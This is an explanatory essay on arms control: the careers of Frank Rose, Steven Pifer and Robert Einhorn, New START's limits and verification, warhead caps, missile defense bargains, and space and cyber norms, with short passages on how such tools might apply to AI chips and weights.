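# Frank Rose, Steven Pifer and Robert Einhorn on arms control and emerging technology

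## The three scholars and the tools of arms control

Frank Rose, Steven Pifer and Robert Einhorn are former U.S. government officials who wrote about arms control at the Brookings Institution, a nonprofit research organization in Washington, D.C. In arms control, rivals agree to limit the number, type, testing or use of weapons, through treaties or political commitments. Pifer writes mainly about negotiated, verified limits on U.S. and Russian nuclear forces. Rose works on voluntary rules of conduct, especially in space. Einhorn has spent much of his career trying to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

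New START, the 2010 treaty that limited U.S. and Russian deployed strategic nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. Kroenig and Marine (2026) write in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* that there is now no enforceable limit on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s. They also cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035. Governments also worry about cyberattacks, artificial intelligence and satellites that can disable other satellites. Negotiators developed most of the tools of arms control for missiles and bombs, and it is unclear how many of them work on these newer technologies.

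### Careers and present posts

Einhorn started earliest of the three, joining the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1972. He stayed until 1986 and served for a time as its representative at the strategic arms reduction talks with the Soviet Union. In 1984 he published *Negotiating from Strength*, a book about leverage in U.S.-Soviet bargaining. He is now best known for his work on nonproliferation, which is policy to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, but his early work was on U.S. and Soviet arsenals. He changed focus later, at the State Department, where he was assistant secretary for nonproliferation from 1999 to 2001.

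After eight years at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, Einhorn returned to government in 2009 as special advisor for nonproliferation and arms control, a position that Secretary of State Hillary Clinton created. He played a leading role in U.S. policy toward Iran's nuclear program, including both sanctions and negotiations. He also worked on the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration's statement of nuclear weapons policy, and headed the U.S. delegation in talks with South Korea on civil nuclear cooperation. He moved to Brookings in May 2013, two years before the final Iran nuclear agreement.

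Pifer joined the Foreign Service in 1978 and spent more than 25 years with the State Department, including postings in Warsaw, Moscow and London. During that time he also served on the U.S. delegation in Geneva that negotiated over intermediate-range nuclear missiles. He handled Russia and Ukraine on the National Security Council staff in 1996 and 1997, was ambassador to Ukraine from 1998 to 2000, and was a deputy assistant secretary of state from 2001 to 2004. He joined Brookings in 2008 and directed its arms control program from 2009 to 2017. He and his Brookings colleague Michael O'Hanlon wrote *The Opportunity* (2012), a book on the next steps in reducing nuclear arms.

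Rose, a generation younger, built his career in Congress and the Pentagon. His curriculum vitae, Brookings' *Frank A. Rose* (2018), begins with a job answering mail for Senator John Kerry in 1994. He worked at the Defense Department from 1999 to 2005, then on the staffs of the House intelligence and armed services committees. In June 2009 he became the State Department's deputy assistant secretary for space and defense policy. His duties in that post included missile defense, military space policy, chemical and biological weapons, and conventional arms control, according to Brookings' announcement when it appointed him in 2018. From December 2014 until 2017 he was assistant secretary for arms control, verification and compliance. Missile defense and space share a good deal of technology, since an interceptor that can hit a warhead above the atmosphere can in principle hit a satellite. Rose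 dealt with both for years before he wrote about them as a scholar.

Rose joined Brookings in March 2018, after eight months at the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the government on space programs. By April 2021 he was co-director of the Brookings center on security and technology, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted when President Biden nominated him to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The NNSA maintains the U.S. warhead stockpile, works to keep nuclear material from spreading and oversees the weapons laboratories. Its budget was about $20 billion a year at the time. Rose held the agency's second-highest post until 2024, so he has the most recent government experience of the three.

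Of the three, only Rose has clearly left Brookings. He is now president of Chevalier Strategic Advisors. *Frank A. Rose*, his author page on the national security law site Just Security, describes the company as an advisory firm working at the intersection of geopolitics and defense technology. *Frank A. Rose* from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, lists the same position and includes two of his articles on AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States.

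Pifer gave up his resident post at Brookings in July 2017, but Brookings still lists him as a nonresident senior fellow. He is also an affiliate of Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation. He still writes often. On September 24, 2026, Brookings published his article on an arms treaty that will probably never take effect. On October 7 it published *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026), in which Pifer argues that the Russian president does not want a nuclear war and raises the threat to bully and coerce.

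Einhorn's position is less clear. His Brookings staff profile, *Robert Einhorn*, still listed him as a senior fellow in August 2026, and he was one of eleven contributors to a piece Brookings published on July 1, 2025. He has stepped back from at least one outside role. *Robert J. Einhorn named ONN Advisory Council Member Emeritus*, an undated notice from Open Nuclear Network, a group that works to reduce nuclear risk, records his move to emeritus status there and also lists him as a Brookings senior fellow. However, Brookings' *Experts* page for the security center omitted both him and Pifer in January 2026. Pifer has published with Brookings since then, so the omission is weak evidence that either man has left.

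The security center took its present name, the Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology, after Phil Knight, a Brookings trustee and co-founder of Nike, gave $15 million to the foreign policy program. Talbott was president of Brookings from 2002 to 2017. According to Brookings' *About the Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology*, the center's scholars study defense modernization, nuclear doctrine, strategic arms control and the effects of new technology on defense, and they treat outer space and cyberspace as new domains of competition.

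The Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Initiative, which Pifer ran and Einhorn joined, is a smaller program within the center. Its narrower scope is almost entirely nuclear: U.S.-Russian reductions, the forces of other nuclear states, deterrence policy, and the problems of Iran and North Korea. According to Brookings' *About the initiative*, during Pifer's time as director it supported a dialogue led by Talbott, former U.S. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and former Russian Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov, whose joint recommendations went to senior officials in both countries. Pifer and Rose were never resident at Brookings together, since Rose arrived eight months after Pifer left his full-time post. The three scholars were not a team with a shared doctrine, so their writings may not form a single position.

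### What the terms mean

Arms control differs from disarmament in that the parties keep weapons and remain rivals. They accept limits because the limits serve each of them. Usually they want strategic stability, a situation in which no side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, even in a severe crisis.

The type of weapon can matter as much as the number. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in fixed silos, with ten warheads on every missile. An attacker who aims two warheads at each enemy silo needs 200 warheads, or 20 missiles. If the attack works, the attacker still has 80 missiles and the other country has none. Both governments know this, and each knows that the other does, so in a crisis both have a reason to fire first. If every missile carries only one warhead, destroying 100 silos still takes 200 warheads, but that now means 200 missiles, twice as many as the attacker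 has. This removes the advantage of striking first. Submarines at sea have a similar effect because an enemy cannot find them to target them.

An agreement that produces this result is worth little if one side can cheat unnoticed. Verification is the inspections, data exchanges and monitoring that each side uses to check that the other is complying. Under a typical nuclear treaty, each side declares what it has and where, the other watches by satellite, and inspectors visit sites to check the declaration. Verification can't catch every violation, but it should reveal any that is large enough to matter, early enough for the other side to respond.

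An arms control treaty between Washington and Moscow binds two countries that already have the weapons, whereas nonproliferation means asking other countries to go without them. This is harder to ask of a government that feels threatened, and nonproliferation often relies on outsiders who control something that government needs.

### Limits, norms and denial

Binding limits are legal obligations that cap how many weapons of a given kind a state may have, or that ban a weapon or an activity outright. New START is a recent example. Their attraction is precision, since inspectors can check a number in a treaty and each military can plan around it. The drawback is the effort of getting every party to agree and then getting legislatures to approve. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, military or civilian. President Clinton signed it in September 1996, and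 the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that thirty years later it has yet to go into effect. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and the United States is one of those that have not. Pifer made the case for U.S. ratification in an article in March 2024.

A norm of behavior is a shared expectation, without legal force, of how responsible states act. A single state can start one. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and other governments then made the same pledge. This required no treaty negotiations or Senate vote, but there are also no inspectors, and a government can drop its pledge without breaking any law. Norms depend on states' concern for their reputations and their fear that others will follow their bad example, and it is fair to doubt how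 much either matters in a war.

Denial means preventing a country from getting the necessary materials and technology. For instance, supplier states may agree not to sell parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The great advantage of denial over a treaty is that the target does not have to consent. But denial works only while suppliers are few and cooperate, and it delays the target without changing what the target wants.

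Diplomats mix these tools in practice. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear program, was meant to prevent proliferation but relied on negotiated limits and inspections, and it followed years of sanctions. Military force has since taken its place, with U.S.-Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the war of 2026. Takeyh (2026) argues in *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* that the 2025 strikes effectively ended the era of stopping proliferation by diplomacy.

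### Why newer technologies are harder to control

A long-range missile is almost ideal for arms control because it has one serious use, belongs to a government and stays in service for decades. It is also about as long as a bus or longer, and it needs a silo, a submarine or a large truck to launch it. An emerging technology can lack any of these features, and each missing feature makes arms control harder in a different way.

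A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, so a ban would also take away something people want. Control is still possible. Inspectors have coped with uranium, which is dual-use, because they can measure how enriched it is. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons generally need around 90 percent. Control is harder when no measurable difference separates the peaceful version of a technology from the dangerous one.

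Ownership matters because a government can agree to give up its own missiles but has to regulate a company's products, and companies have trade secrets to protect from inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, offers a precedent because it sends international inspectors into private chemical plants. Agreeing on those inspections took years of negotiation, with the industry closely involved.

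Rapid technical change makes treaties harder to draft. A treaty has to define what it limits, usually by features such as range or weight. If engineers can change those features within months, the definition goes out of date while diplomats are still negotiating it. A numerical limit is also meaningless if outsiders can't count what it covers, and satellites, cyber operations and AI software differ most in how easily outsiders can count them.

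Satellites are easy to count because radars and telescopes on the ground can track them, but their operators' intent is hard to observe. A spacecraft with a robotic arm that can approach and repair a broken satellite can also approach and wreck a working one. That would make it an anti-satellite weapon, which is any weapon that damages, destroys or disables satellites. A cap on the number of satellites would restrict commerce, since private companies operate most working satellites, and would not address this danger. A rule about conduct, such as how close one country's spacecraft may come to another's without warning, would at least cover something both sides can observe.

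Cyber operations, which break into computer systems to spy on, disrupt or damage them, are harder to control in nearly every respect. The attacker typically finds a flaw in a program and writes code that exploits it to gain access. That access lets the attacker copy files or erase them, so espionage, which states have never agreed to give up, looks much like preparation for sabotage. A missile still works after an inspector has counted it, but if a state showed an inspector the software flaw on which its attack depended, the other side could fix the flaw and the attack would no longer work. No government therefore has a reason to make an honest declaration. The remaining option is rules about targets and effects, such as a promise not to attack hospitals, and even these require investigators to work out who was responsible for an attack.

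AI software shares several of these difficulties. None of the three men made his career in AI policy, so anyone who applies their tools to AI is drawing their own inference. A trained AI system consists largely of its weights, a file of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and the same system may help a hospital read scans and an army pick targets. Private companies build the leading systems and replace them within months. An inspector would learn very little from counting copies, because one copy running on enough computers can do far more than a thousand idle ones.

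Governments can count and withhold the hardware used to train the most capable AI systems, roughly as they can with centrifuge parts in the nuclear case. Training these systems takes large numbers of specialized chips in data centers that are hard to conceal, and only a few companies can make the best chips. The comparison weakens once the chips are in place. An inspector who finds enrichment equipment can take a sample and measure what it has been producing, but nobody can tell from outside a data center whether the chips are training a weapons system or recommending films.

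## Steven Pifer on negotiated limits and verification

Pifer's proposals start with missiles, bombers and the warheads they carry, all of which inspectors can count. New START was the last treaty to limit these weapons for the United States and Russia, and most of his recommendations since 2018 have been to extend it or replace it with something broader.

### How New START worked

*The Future of Strategic Arms Control* (Pifer, 2018) lists the treaty's three limits for each side: 1,550 deployed strategic warheads; 700 deployed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched missiles and nuclear-capable bombers; and 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The third limit covered empty silos and submarine tubes. Without it, a country could have kept hundreds of spare launchers and loaded them in a crisis. Bombers normally have no nuclear weapons on board, so each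 counted as one warhead even though it can carry several. Each side could therefore deliver somewhat more weapons than the official count.

To check the numbers, the two governments exchanged detailed data on their forces every six months and sent about 2,000 notifications of changes a year. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could pick a missile, count its warheads and compare the result with the declaration. Eighteen inspections can't cover a whole arsenal, but a government that had lied about many of its missiles would risk being caught because it could not know which one the inspectors would choose.

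The 2002 Moscow treaty had no counting rules and no verification. President George W. Bush had suggested that each side declare its planned force level, and agreed to a treaty because Russian President Vladimir Putin pushed for one. The treaty limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 "operationally deployed" strategic warheads, but the two sides never agreed on a definition of the phrase, so each government could decide for itself which warheads to include. This mattered less than it might have because START I, an older treaty with its own inspections, stayed in force until December 2009.

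When Pifer wrote in 2018, New START was due to expire in 2021 unless the U.S. and Russian presidents extended it. He thought tight budgets might prevent a sudden arms race if it lapsed, but that warhead numbers could rise gradually. U.S. Trident submarine missiles carried four or five warheads on average and could carry eight. The Navy could therefore add 600 to 800 warheads from its reserves to every 200 missiles, without building new ones. Russia's heavy Sarmat missile would also have room for more warheads. Pifer also worried that losing information about each other's forces would make each military assume the worst and spend more as a result. He feared that China might expand its forces once U.S. and Russian forces were no longer limited.

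Washington and Moscow extended the treaty to February 2026, but much of the information exchange ended earlier, when Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, calls the treaty a "hollow shell" from that point on. Pifer's worry about China also looks different now. By his own later figures, China's arsenal grew from 250 warheads in 2015 to 600 in early 2026, while New START was in force. Limits on the United States and Russia did not prevent China's buildup, so the absence of those limits can't be its main cause.

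### A cap on every warhead

New START did not count warheads that either side had taken off missiles and put in storage, and it never covered nonstrategic weapons, which are mostly shorter-range arms for use in a regional war. In *Nuclear Arms Control in the 2020s*, Pifer estimated that the treaty's limits did not cover 60 to 65 percent of the active U.S. and Russian stockpiles.

In *Enhancing Strategic Stability*, Pifer (2021) proposed a single limit on all nuclear warheads, perhaps 2,500 each for the United States and Russia. Russia has far more nonstrategic weapons, close to 2,000 by his estimate, while the United States has more strategic warheads in reserve. A single limit would mean each could give up some of the weapons it has in excess. Starting from the stockpiles he cites, the United States would cut 1,300 warheads, from 3,800 to 2,500 (34 percent), and Russia would cut 1,800, from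 4,300 to 2,500 (42 percent).

Within the total, no more than 1,000 warheads could be on deployed long-range missiles and new kinds of strategic systems, because a government can launch those fastest. The rest, including bombs and cruise missiles for bombers, would stay in storage. Pifer has been flexible about the exact figure. His 2018 version set the total at 2,000, and in 2021 he wrote that even a higher cap would be a breakthrough if it covered every warhead.

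The hard part is verifying warheads in storage. New START's inspectors counted warheads on missiles, which are large and need launchers, but a stored warhead needs no launcher and can be moved in an ordinary truck. Pifer calls monitoring declared storage sites a difficult but not insoluble problem, and he may be right. Undeclared sites are a bigger worry, because an inspector can confirm that a bunker holds the 200 warheads on the list and learn nothing about 50 more somewhere else. Pifer's 2021 articles do not explain how inspectors would find those, which is the weakest point in his proposal.

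Pifer describes a less demanding alternative that other experts have suggested. Each side would move its nonstrategic warheads to a few storage sites, away from the bases that house the missiles and aircraft that deliver them. Inspectors would check that the bases held no warheads but would not count the ones in storage. Confirming that a bunker is empty is easier than counting weapons whose design the owner wants to keep secret, but this approach would not establish the total number of warheads.

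### China and the case for one more bilateral treaty

In 2021 Pifer argued that China did not belong in the negotiation because it had no more than about 300 warheads. He reasoned that the United States and Russia would not reduce to that level or agree to let China build up to theirs, and that China would not sign a treaty that set a lower limit for it than for them. He proposed that the United States and Russia make their own cuts and ask China, Britain and France each to promise not to increase its total while those cuts continued.

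Pifer made much the same case with updated figures in February 2026 in *What comes after New START?*, which Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) republished. He put China at 600 warheads and cited a Defense Department projection of 1,000 in 2030, compared with 3,700 for the United States and 4,300 for Russia. He wrote that the gap still left room for one more bilateral agreement. The article proposes no new cap, but his 2021 figure can be used to test that claim. The last row uses the 2035 projection that Kroenig and Marine cite.

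| China's warheads | A 2,500 cap as a multiple of China's total |
|---|---|
| About 300 (2021) | 8.3 |
| 600 (2026) | 4.2 |
| 1,000 (projected, 2030) | 2.5 |
| 1,500 (projected, 2035) | 1.7 |

By the end of a ten-year treaty that took effect in 2027, China would have more than half as many warheads as the United States. Kroenig and Marine conclude that bilateral frameworks have become "structurally inadequate." But these numbers weaken Pifer's case less than they appear to. If China has 1,000 warheads in 2030 and the United States and Russia keep what they have today, the United States would have 3,700 warheads against a combined 5,300, or 70 percent of its rivals' total. Under the cap, it would have 2,500 against 3,500, or 71 percent. The percentage barely changes because Russia would give up more warheads than the United States would.

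The better objection is that a cap would limit how the United States could respond to a Chinese buildup. If China builds hundreds of new missile silos, U.S. planners may want more warheads to aim at them, which the cap would prevent whatever the ratio. A short-term treaty would ease this concern, as would a right to withdraw if China's forces exceeded an agreed number.

A three-way treaty has problems of its own. U.S.-Russian agreements have generally given both sides equal limits, and Pifer doubts that Washington would let Russia and China each have as many weapons as the United States. China has also shown no wish to take part. When U.S. and Russian officials met in Vienna in June 2020, the U.S. negotiator put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs. The Chinese government called the display "unserious, unprofessional, and unappealing."

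Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, for 80 minutes, with nuclear weapons on the agenda, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. There are still no two-way or three-way negotiations on limits. Pifer's most modest suggestion is that all five powers warn each other of strategic missile launches. Washington and Moscow already do this under a 1988 agreement, and Moscow and Beijing have a similar arrangement. Extending the practice might suit the new dialogue better than a treaty would.

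### Trading away missile defense

Russia has usually demanded concessions, especially on missile defense, in return for any limit on all its warheads. It worries that if a US first strike destroyed most of its missiles on the ground, US defenses would have to stop only the few that survived. Those defenses could then look much more useful than they would against a full attack.

Pifer does not think current U.S. defenses come close to this. He counts 44 ground-based interceptors protecting the country from long-range missiles, and Russia or China could easily overwhelm them. He sees this as a reason to bargain, since Washington would be giving up little. In 2021 he suggested a limited-duration agreement that would leave enough interceptors to deal with North Korea but too few to threaten Russia's deterrent. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a precedent. After a 1974 amendment, it allowed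 each side one site with 100 launchers. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty in 2002.

In *Should U.S. Missile Defenses Be a Part of Arms Control Negotiations* (2021), Pifer accepts that limiting missile defenses could weaken protection against a North Korean attack. He weighs this against the expense of the systems, their doubtful performance and the danger of a race between offense and defense that leaves nobody safer. It is also unclear whether Moscow would insist on limits to U.S. missile defenses. In 2020 U.S. and Russian negotiators discussed a one-year freeze on all warheads, and some Russian experts say U.S. defenses no longer worry Moscow. Pifer thinks most of them still regard such limits as a condition of a deal.

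Congress is a larger obstacle. Republicans there have pressed for limits on Russia's nonstrategic weapons while opposing any on U.S. missile defense, and a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In 2018 Pifer saw little chance that senators would accept limits on missile defense, so he returned to a 2013 U.S. offer that stopped short of a treaty. Each country would declare every year how many interceptors, launchers and key radars it had, and how many it expected to have in each of the next ten years. Russia could then judge whether the defenses threatened its missiles. However, Moscow had wanted binding limits on the number, speed and location of interceptors, and the 2013 offer produced no agreement.

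Trump's Golden Dome plan, announced in 2025, makes the bargain both more valuable and harder to strike. Pifer's 2021 compromise could work because U.S. defenses were officially meant to stop a small attack by a country like North Korea, and they could still do that under a limit. Golden Dome is meant to be an impenetrable shield against Russia and China as well. No limit can both reassure Russia that its missiles would get through and let the United States build a shield that stops them.

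On the other hand, the plan gives both rivals more reason to talk. Pifer writes that they worry less about existing interceptors than about future ones, and seem particularly concerned about weapons in space, a key element of Golden Dome. He thinks Trump would probably have to discuss the program's scale, pace and types of interceptor, and offer limits or at least a good deal of transparency. Initial cost estimates exceed half a trillion dollars, so Washington might be trading away something it would never finish, though a government that believes in missile defense won't see it that way. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed enormous nuclear cuts but failed to agree because Reagan would not confine missile defense research to the laboratory. Brookings' *Arms Control & Nonproliferation* page lists an article by Pifer on that summit, dated to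 its fortieth anniversary.

Russia might demand talks on long-range conventional missiles as well as concessions on missile defense, because it describes its nonstrategic weapons as an offset to U.S. and NATO conventional forces. In 2021 Pifer called a limit on all of these missiles "a bridge too far."

### Inspections without limits

Albertson took part in the New START negotiations and is now deputy director of a security research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Although he criticizes Pifer, he agrees with him on the need for a legally binding U.S.-Russian treaty and on sending inspectors into warhead storage sites. But he would drop the numerical limits, or set them safely above New START's, so that the United States could respond to China. The treaty would consist of data exchanges, notifications and inspections covering total arsenals. It would last five years, with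 an option for five more. Under agreed conditions, the United States could leave if China expanded its arsenal too far, and Russia could leave if the United States expanded its missile defenses too far.

This would most directly restore each side's knowledge of the other's forces, which Pifer feared losing in 2018, but it would do nothing about the upward creep. It also depends on Russia accepting verification, which Russia keeps refusing. In 2020 Moscow accepted a one-year freeze on warheads but rejected any verification of it. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's numerical limits for another year, again without its verification measures, and Washington did not take up the offer. Albertson proposes inspections without the numerical limits Russia was willing to accept. Pifer's package is harder to negotiate, but it at least offers Moscow something it has asked for.

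Other colleagues would settle for less than either man. In Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age*, Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon, Pifer's former co-author, argue for political commitments and parallel declarations to keep uncertainty from turning into worst-case assumptions until a formal agreement becomes possible.

Albertson's sharpest complaint is that arms control supporters push ideas with no bipartisan backing in Washington. His example is Pifer's *The logic for US ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2024). Pifer now seems to accept the political point. On September 24, 2026, thirty years to the day after Clinton signed the test ban, Brookings published Pifer's article *The most pro-US arms treaty … likely won't ever take effect*. Its date and title leave little doubt that it is about the test ban. The usual argument is that the ban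 favors the United States by preserving its lead in test data, since the country conducted about half of all nuclear tests before stopping in 1992. If the Senate won't approve even that treaty, limits on Golden Dome have very poor prospects, as does Albertson's own treaty, which would need the same two-thirds vote.

Russia's motives are also in dispute. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Pifer finds in his October 2026 article on Putin's threats that the Kremlin does not follow through when it raises the prospect of nuclear use in implausible circumstances. Pifer had already written in the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine and its partners can't ignore the threats. If he is right that Putin nonetheless does not want a nuclear war, that is encouraging for arms control, which needs both sides to fear the same outcome. But Putin gains from Western uncertainty about what he might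 do. Albertson argues that Moscow and Beijing see value in creating risk, and a leader who uses risk as leverage has less reason to sign agreements that reduce it.

### Hypersonic weapons, space and cyber

Pifer judges newer technologies one at a time, mainly by whether each side could see what the other was doing. A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched on a rocket, then glides through the upper atmosphere, changing course. The other side can detect the launch but may have little idea of the target. In the U.S. view, New START did not cover these vehicles because they do not follow a ballistic path. In 2018 Pifer thought governments might keep their numbers small because of the cost, and that there might still be time to negotiate a ban on testing and production that included China. The chance for such a ban has mostly gone, since Russia put its first Avangard glide vehicles into service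 in December 2019. By 2021 he was suggesting limits on a narrower group, such as hypersonic weapons with conventional warheads.

A different New START rule shows how to handle weapons that inspectors can't easily tell apart. It counted every warhead on a long-range ballistic missile toward the limit, whether nuclear or conventional, so nobody had to determine which type it was.

Pifer sees little prospect of a general ban on military activity in space and prefers narrow rules. He suggests banning anti-satellite tests that create debris, banning space weapons for striking targets on the ground, and setting "keep out" zones around declared satellites, such as those that warn of missile launches. Other countries could monitor these zones from the ground for breaches.

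Pifer is much less hopeful about cyber operations. The most useful pledge would be to stay out of the other side's early-warning satellites and nuclear command systems, because a government that thinks it is losing control of its weapons may feel pressure to use them. Pifer would not object to such a pledge, but he writes that neither side should rely on it much, since an intrusion could go undetected. Successful malware is designed to escape notice and can sit in a network for years, whereas a satellite might spot a hidden missile. Inspection is the usual answer to hidden cheating, but neither country would let the other's experts search its nuclear command network, because they would learn how to attack it.

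Pifer's 2018 and 2021 agendas cover cyber and space but not AI, and his February 2026 article does not mention AI either, so applying this reasoning to AI is an inference. Some of it applies directly. If two governments promised to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, each would need access to the other's command software to check compliance, and technicians could install a different version the day after the inspectors left. The promise might still be worth making, but it would be a statement of intent, much like the cyber pledge.

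This reasoning applies less well to training large AI systems, because inspectors can count the chips that training requires. Checking for absence may be more useful here than the cyber comparison. Inspectors could confirm that a site held no large cluster of chips, or count all the chips there, as they counted warheads under New START, without establishing what the chips were for. Christopher Chyba, a Princeton scientist who works on security policy, made a similar distinction in *New Technologies and Strategic Stability* (2020). He thought formal limits on some new weapons were technically possible, but that enabling technologies, which serve many purposes, are poorly suited to arms control that depends on effective verification. For those technologies, he recommended that rivals at least discuss how a crisis could escalate.

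## Frank Rose on voluntary norms for space and new technology

Pifer would supplement limits on nuclear forces with a few narrow rules for space. Rose starts with space, where he thinks non-binding rules are the most governments can realistically get.

Rose (2018), in *Safeguarding the Heavens*, begins with space debris. The United States was then tracking more than 22,000 objects at least 10 centimeters across, of which only about 1,700 were working satellites. Debris moves so fast that even a fragment smaller than a millimeter can cause problems. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile, adding more than 3,000 large pieces of debris, some of which may stay in orbit for hundreds of years. These pieces have since passed close to China's satellites hundreds of times. A government that blows up a satellite can't keep the debris away from its other satellites,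 so even rivals have some reason to agree on restraint.

Rose argues that norms make bad behavior easier to call out by defining it, make crowded orbits safer through common practices, and can reduce the risk that rivals misread each other and enter a conflict by accident. He does not offer norms as a substitute for military measures such as satellites that can better survive an attack.

He then draws six lessons for Washington from the previous decade of space diplomacy:

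- Prefer agreements without legal force, because treaties take too long to negotiate and ratify.
- Consult allies and newer partners such as India.
- Keep talking to Russia and China.
- Get all the major space powers to agree.
- Tie security proposals to the need to keep orbits usable.
- Bring in the companies that operate satellites.

### The successes

The UN Debris Mitigation Guidelines of 2007 began as recommendations drafted by a joint committee of the world's main space agencies. Under the guidelines, operators should release less debris in normal operations, reduce the chance of collisions and avoid destroying objects on purpose. Several countries have since written them into national law. Rose also credits them with helping to create a strong norm against tests like China's.

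The guidelines allow a deliberate break-up if it is necessary and happens low enough that the fragments soon fall back to Earth. In February 2008 the U.S. Navy shot down a failed American spy satellite with a missile defense interceptor. The U.S. government said it was protecting people from the toxic fuel on board. According to *Contesting the heavens* (Bower and Lantis, 2023), many analysts saw the shootdown as a demonstration of what the interceptor could do.

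The next success came from a UN group of governmental experts, in which Rose was the U.S. member. The group's 2013 report recommended that governments publish their space policies, notify each other of risky activities and allow visits to launch sites. The United States, Russia and China then co-sponsored a General Assembly resolution on space security for the first time. Rose gives much of the credit to earlier talks between Washington and Moscow. The report's recommendations were modest, however. In *Arms Control in Outer Space*, a State Department paper he wrote as an assistant secretary of state, Ford (2020) called the report sensible advice that responsible space powers were already following in many respects.

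The third success was a broader set of guidelines on keeping space usable over the long term, covering matters such as data sharing, space weather and national regulation. A UN committee began work on them in 2010 and agreed on the first 12 in 2016. Nine more were close to approval when Rose wrote, and the committee adopted all 21 in 2019. Companies took part in the process, which mattered because commercial activity made up 76 percent of the world's space economy in 2016.

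### The failures

In 2008, Russia and China proposed a treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that acts only by consensus. The treaty, which they revised in 2014, would have banned placing weapons in orbit and using or threatening force against objects there. The United States opposed it, and Rose lists three objections.

One objection was that the draft did not adequately define a weapon in space. Ford doubts that anyone could, because almost any spacecraft that can maneuver can also ram a satellite. A broad definition would ban repair craft, while a narrow one would miss real weapons. He compares the task to banning "hand weapons" when every hand can make a fist. Negotiators had met the same problem in 1978 and 1979, when Moscow insisted that a U.S.-Soviet agreement on anti-satellite weapons cover the American space shuttle.

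Another objection concerned verification, for which the draft contained no binding measures. Its sponsors proposed to negotiate them later. Ford considers it unfeasible to inspect thousands of satellites at close range, and the inspecting spacecraft might cause a collision.

The United States also objected that the draft did not address ground-based weapons, like the missile China had tested. Another U.S. complaint, according to Bower and Lantis, was that a country could still develop, build and store space weapons on Earth, then put them into orbit soon after leaving the treaty.

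These are good reasons to reject the draft but weaker reasons to refuse to negotiate. Russia and China acknowledged many of the problems and suggested settling them in talks, but U.S. officials proposed no changes.

The two countries had more success with a General Assembly resolution encouraging governments to pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space. It received 121 votes, while more than 50 countries voted no or abstained. The United States opposed it for the same reasons it opposed the treaty. By 2020 Ford was arguing that Russia had already done what the pledge forbids. In 2017 a Russian satellite had released a smaller one, which fired an object into space at about 250 kilometers per hour. Ford also noted that China had declined to make the pledge.

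The code of conduct that the European Union proposed in 2008 had no legal force, so it should have been easier for countries to accept. Rose blames its collapse in 2015 on poor diplomacy. The EU did not win over Russia and China early on, and officials from other countries often told him that nobody had consulted them. Russian colleagues complained that the EU had stolen the idea from Moscow. Rose thinks that if Russia had signed, China would probably have followed.

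Rose leaves out his own government's part in the failure. According to Bower and Lantis, the Obama administration backed the effort without committing itself and eventually declined to join. One senior U.S. diplomat called the code "too restrictive." Rose was a State Department official responsible for space policy for most of those years, so he describes the failure as a participant, and his account favors his own side.

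### Does agreement among the major powers decide the outcome?

Rose's most important claim is that norms succeed when all the major space powers accept them. His six cases fit it exactly.

| Initiative | Legally binding? | Did the U.S., Russia and China all agree? | Rose's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris guidelines | No | Yes | Success |
| 2013 expert report | No | Yes | Success |
| Sustainability guidelines | No | Yes | Success |
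| Draft treaty on weapons in space | Yes | No | Failure |
| No-first-placement pledge | No | No | Failure |
| EU code of conduct | No | No | Failure |

The close fit may come from how success is defined. In a body that works by consensus, any major power can block a text, so if success means adoption, it requires major-power agreement by definition. The no-first-placement pledge did not need consensus, and a clear majority of UN members voted for it, but Rose still counts it as a failure because of the countries that did not vote for it.

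His cases are also weaker evidence about legal form than he suggests. Two of the five voluntary proposals failed, and one failed treaty is little evidence against treaties. His list of the biggest advances in space security includes the legally binding Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

A better measure of a norm is whether it changes how governments behave. On November 15, 2021, Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 trackable fragments. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their spacecraft. Russia had accepted the debris guidelines and co-sponsored the 2013 resolution, but it destroyed the satellite anyway. The missile test is also some evidence against Rose's view that a shared interest in clean orbits makes norms work, since Russia put its own cosmonauts at risk.

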